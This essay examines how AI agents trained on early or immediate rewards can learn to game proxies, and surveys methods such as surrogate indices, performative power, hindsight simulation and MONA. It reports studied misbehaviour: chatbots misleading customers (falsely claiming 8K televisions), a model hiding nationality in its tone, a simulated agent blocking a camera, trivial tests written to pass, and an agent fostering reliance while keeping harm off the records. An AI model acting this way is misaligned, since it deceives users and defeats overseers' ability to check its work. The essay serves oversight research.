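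Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside, and ignored who had received the training in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. They then estimated the programme's effect on employment in Riverside over nine years, using employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters, and came close to the measured effect. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the real nine-year results, because a prediction leaves out much of the luck that affects people after the first six quarters.

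The method depends on three assumptions:

- The two groups in the experiment are comparable, which random assignment ensures.
- The treatment affects the late outcome only through the early results, and no hidden factor affects both.
- The early results predict the late outcome in the same way in the experiment as in the older records.

A firm with only these two datasets cannot test the assumptions. Athey and colleagues could test them only because they also had the results they had set aside.

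They also explain how the method can go wrong. Suppose an index based on clicks is built from records of informative advertisements, where people who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks without interesting anyone in the product, so the index predicts sales that never happen. Adding the time people spend on the website to the index should reduce the error. They make the same point about schools that teach to the test, where one score is a poor guide to the long-run benefit and several scores are a better one.

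Rewarding an agent on the early results makes this kind of error much more likely, because training favours anything that raises them, whether or not it improves the late outcome. Suppose smooth ordering, before the purchasing agent arrived, was a sign of experienced staff who could also change suppliers quickly. In those records, each 10-point rise in the share of orders without queries was associated with switching suppliers two days faster. The agent then raises the share by 20 points through its own channel. The index predicts a switch four days faster, although the channel has made switching take weeks longer.

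A firm could reduce this risk by including early results in the index that the agent isn't rewarded for, and by checking the index's predictions against results from firms that have used the agent for a year. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. An index built before the firm started using the agent would still need checking, since the agent may produce the same early results in a new way.

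### How much the agent could change

Another approach asks how much a system could change people's behaviour if its owner used it differently. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define this for a firm that runs an algorithm used by a population U:

P = max over actions f of (1/|U|) · Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what participant *u* does now, z_f(u) is what *u* would do if the firm took action *f*, and dist measures the difference between them. Performative power is the largest average change the firm could cause. An investigator has to choose which behaviour to measure but does not need to know the firm's goals or define its market.

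Hardt and colleagues use performative power to distinguish learning from steering. A video platform can predict what people will watch by studying their habits, or it can change those habits to make them easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits how much the platform can gain from steering. In their model of competition, a monopoly has the most power, while two firms offering perfect substitutes may have none.

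To use that limit to show that an agent has little to gain from influence, an auditor would have to show that power is low. An experiment can reveal high power but can't rule it out, because it tests only some of the possible actions and so gives only a minimum.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power in online search. They were interested in the case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. They built a browser extension that rearranged search results at random in about 40 milliseconds, before the user saw the page. From September 2023 to January 2024, it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, almost all on Google.

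In its normal position, the first ordinary result received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it received 24%, a relative loss of 44%. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. On pages that normally included a shopping box, moving the first result down one place and also showing ads and boxes reduced its clicks by 66%, compared with leaving it in first place without them.

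These are large effects, although the researchers recruited the participants personally, and only 3.2% of the recorded events involved a shopping box. The researchers also assume that rearranging one page does not affect what a person does in later searches. The experiment therefore measures Google's power over the current click, and includes any habits or trust built up over years only as they affect that click.

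A firm could track accumulated influence by repeating this kind of test. Suppose the purchasing agent gives staff a shortlist of three equally good suppliers, and the firm randomises the order. If the order made no difference, staff would choose the first-listed supplier a third of the time. If they chose it 40% of the time in the first month and 80% a year later, the agent's power over their choices would have grown considerably. About 20 shortlists from each period would usually be enough to detect this change. The test would not show whether staff had become careless or had good reason to trust the agent.

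### The trouble with waiting

Suppose the firm wants late harm to count in training, so it waits 26 weeks before calculating the reward for a pick. By then, 41% of the pick's later effect on the reward has appeared. But the wait also creates a 26-week credit window, and picks that build reliance start to increase the reward at 12 weeks, so training now rewards the behaviour the firm hoped to catch.

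Whether a longer wait would help depends on when the harm appears and whether the firm records it. Suppose each reliance-building pick brings a total gain of 0.5 but eventually causes the firm a loss of 0.75, all of which appears after 60 weeks, when the vendor raises its price.

| Credit window | Gain counted | Net reward if the firm records the harm | Net reward if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
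| 4 weeks | 0.039 | −0.061 | −0.061 |
| 26 weeks | 0.204 | +0.104 | +0.104 |
| 52 weeks | 0.325 | +0.225 | +0.225 |
| 78 weeks | 0.397 | −0.453 | +0.297 |

If the firm records the harm, the worst window ends just before the harm appears. If it doesn't, each extension of the window makes reliance more attractive. A four-week window avoids both problems but leaves out every other kind of late harm. For example, the agent could choose cheap parts that fail after six months, and its reward would never reflect the failures.

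Continual training makes a long wait harder still. If the vendor updates the agent every five hours, as Cursor does with its coding agent, 26 weeks spans about 870 checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. If each update raised the probability of a certain pick by 0.1% of its current value, the agent would go from making that pick 20% of the time to making it 48% of the time. The late result would then reach a model that behaves quite differently from the one that made the choice.

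The firm could instead count late harm but ignore late gains. In the example, a reliance-building pick would then lower the reward by 0.1 at first and by another 0.75 after 60 weeks, so building reliance would never increase the reward. The firm would still have to measure the harm, and the agent would have an incentive to use its influence to keep harm out of the records. For instance, if late penalties depended on staff complaints, the agent would be penalized less if the staff forgot what other suppliers could offer.

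### Ratings after a simulated outcome

A simulation could provide the delayed result without the wait. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed such a method for chatbots that give advice. Many chatbots learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings determine the reward. If people rate a conversation as soon as it ends, they have to guess how well the advice will turn out, and the chatbot can improve its rating by making them too optimistic.

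Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing the same conversation:

foresight value = E[utility | what the user believes after the conversation]

hindsight value = E[utility | what a separate model of the world predicts]

The chatbot can raise the foresight value without helping anyone, because its words can change the user's beliefs. Its words affect the hindsight value only through what the user does next. In the new method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. A language model then simulates the outcome, and an evaluator sees that outcome before judging the conversation. The simulation can contain mistakes, but the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the user about them.

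In the main test, the chatbot helped people choose between three products whose features it could see but the user could not. A user who bought nothing received a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature received −1. Otherwise, utility was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the user paid. Liang and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to play the users and judges, collected 11,000 comparisons for each task, and trained smaller Llama models on those comparisons.

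When models were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. One of these models told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, although none did. The model trained with hindsight said that none of them met the requirement.

Liang and colleagues then tried two trained models on 200 people. Ratings ran from 1 to 5.

| Reward based on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Average utility | Share who regretted buying |
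|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. Training with hindsight also helped on other tasks. On a set of tests of whether models make up answers, a model trained this way averaged 0.50, compared with 0.43 for one trained on immediate ratings and 0.44 for the original model.

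The chatbot couldn't change whether the television had 8K resolution, but the purchasing agent does change the conditions it will work under later. A realistic simulation of the next six months would include the smooth orders that come from reliance, and an evaluator who saw them would probably approve. So the simulation removes the 26-week delay but can still reward influence, just as a 26-week credit window can.

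A simulation has one advantage over waiting, because it can include events that may never happen. The firm could simulate an attempt to replace the agent after six months and show the evaluator how long it took. But the simulator would have to model how reliance on the agent affects that time, which is what the firm finds hard to measure. Liang and colleagues caution that a simple simulation may not capture long and complicated chains of cause and effect.

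### Approval by forecast

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose relying on a forecast instead of an outcome, a method they call myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. They are concerned that an agent could earn a high reward through several steps that each look acceptable, and that the overseer may not notice the problem.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at step *i* that maximises

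rᵢ + E[γ · rᵢ₊₁ + γ² · rᵢ₊₂ + …]

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ discounts later rewards. MONA replaces everything after the first term:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the overseer's approval, her forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. She must give it without using the action's results. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways she expects to be useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to affect its current reward and approval, but none to affect later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

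They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It received a reward for correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests.
- A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them from the rewritten text. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions.
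- A simple simulated agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. If it first blocked the camera with a box, it could push in both boxes and earn the reward twice. It learned to do this when training looked far enough ahead, but not with MONA.

Farquhar and colleagues also used the loan task to test approval based on outcomes. They replaced the overseer's judgement of the rewritten application with the result of having a fixed copy of the model finish the task. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through its tone, even though training rewarded only one step at a time. Simulated hindsight could therefore have the same problem when an agent's earlier steps can influence later ones, and Farquhar and colleagues criticise Liang and colleagues' method on this ground.

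They rank ways of forming approval from safest to least safe. The safest is for the overseer to predict how she would finish the task herself, though this limits the agent to plans she could carry out. They expect that predicting how useful the step will be if the agent continues will often work better. The least safe way is to wait for the outcome and calculate approval from it, which is the same as ordinary training.

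MONA lowers performance because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts at first and turned out to be brilliant. They wrote in January 2025 that the systems of the time probably did not need MONA. The method does not address single steps that are harmful, so each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge.

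### A price for each action

A related proposal, in Chen's (2026) *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, would charge the agent for expected harm at the moment it acts. It treats each action with outside effects somewhat like an insurance risk. The charge is the risk of loss if the agent acts, minus the risk if it takes a safe default, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. The contract fixes this default in advance. The agent has a budget for these charges, and if an action might exceed it, the system blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a person.

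Chen's formula for accumulated exposure deals neatly with harm that builds up in small steps. If E is the exposure so far and an action adds ΔE, the charge is

Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E)

where Φ gives the total charge for any level of exposure. For example, if Φ(E) is E² and each reliance-building pick adds one unit, the first pick costs 1 and the 50th costs 99. The total is 2,500 whether the agent makes the picks one at a time or all at once. A reviewer who looks at one week's change would find the 50th pick the least remarkable, but here it is the most expensive.

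This works only if the firm can observe the exposure and attribute each increase to an action, which Chen assumes. Under the formula, an agent can also still avoid charges by spreading its actions over several accounts or companies that the contract treats separately. The working paper proves these properties mathematically but does not test them on a real agent.

### What the forecaster has to foresee

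MONA comes closest to avoiding the conflict between waiting for harm and rewarding influence, because it never rewards the agent for later results. How well it works for the purchasing agent depends on the forecast. In the earlier example, a reliance-building pick loses 0.1 now, gains 0.5 later and does 0.75 of harm.

| What the overseer foresees | Approval | Approval minus the immediate cost |
|---|---|---|
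| Neither the gain nor the harm | 0 | −0.10 |
| All of the gain and none of the harm | +0.50 | +0.40 |
| All of both | −0.25 | −0.35 |

An overseer who foresees no later effects is safer in this case than one who foresees only the gain. She gives the agent no reason to build reliance, and the immediate downside still discourages it. If there were no immediate downside, training would neither encourage nor discourage reliance, so a habit from earlier training could persist.

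An overseer who foresees only the gain would reward reliance more strongly than any credit window in the earlier table does, because her forecast includes gains that would take years to arrive. If she foresees all of the gain, her approval discourages the pick only if she also foresees at least 53% of the harm.

Ordinary records make the one-sided forecast more likely, because even a diligent overseer will find evidence of the gain in them but none of the harm. If a vendor trained an automated forecaster on the same records, later rewards would again influence what the agent learns, through the forecaster. To correct the forecast, the firm needs evidence from drills or from weeks without the agent. It can use this evidence to judge a class of picks without crediting any pick with its own later results.

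If pricing software in the German petrol market learned over a year that undercutting a rival did not pay, it could do so because it received credit for later profits. Software trained with MONA would avoid undercutting only if an overseer forecast that holding back would be worthwhile. A station owner might well approve that strategy, since higher prices benefit her, but she would do so knowingly, and an investigator could ask her about it.

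Diffuse effects on outsiders are harder to detect and prevent. Suppose the purchasing agent runs at thousands of firms and slightly prefers large suppliers, so that some small ones close over several years. An overseer judging a single order would not foresee this, so her approval would not account for it. Under MONA, training would not reward the agent for later gains from weaker competition. But if large suppliers are a little cheaper today, the agent will still choose them, and the small suppliers will still close. Neither a drill at one firm nor a week without the agent would reveal the loss. Finding it would require comparing whole markets that use the agent with markets that do not, over several years, and there may be too few such markets to give a clear answer.
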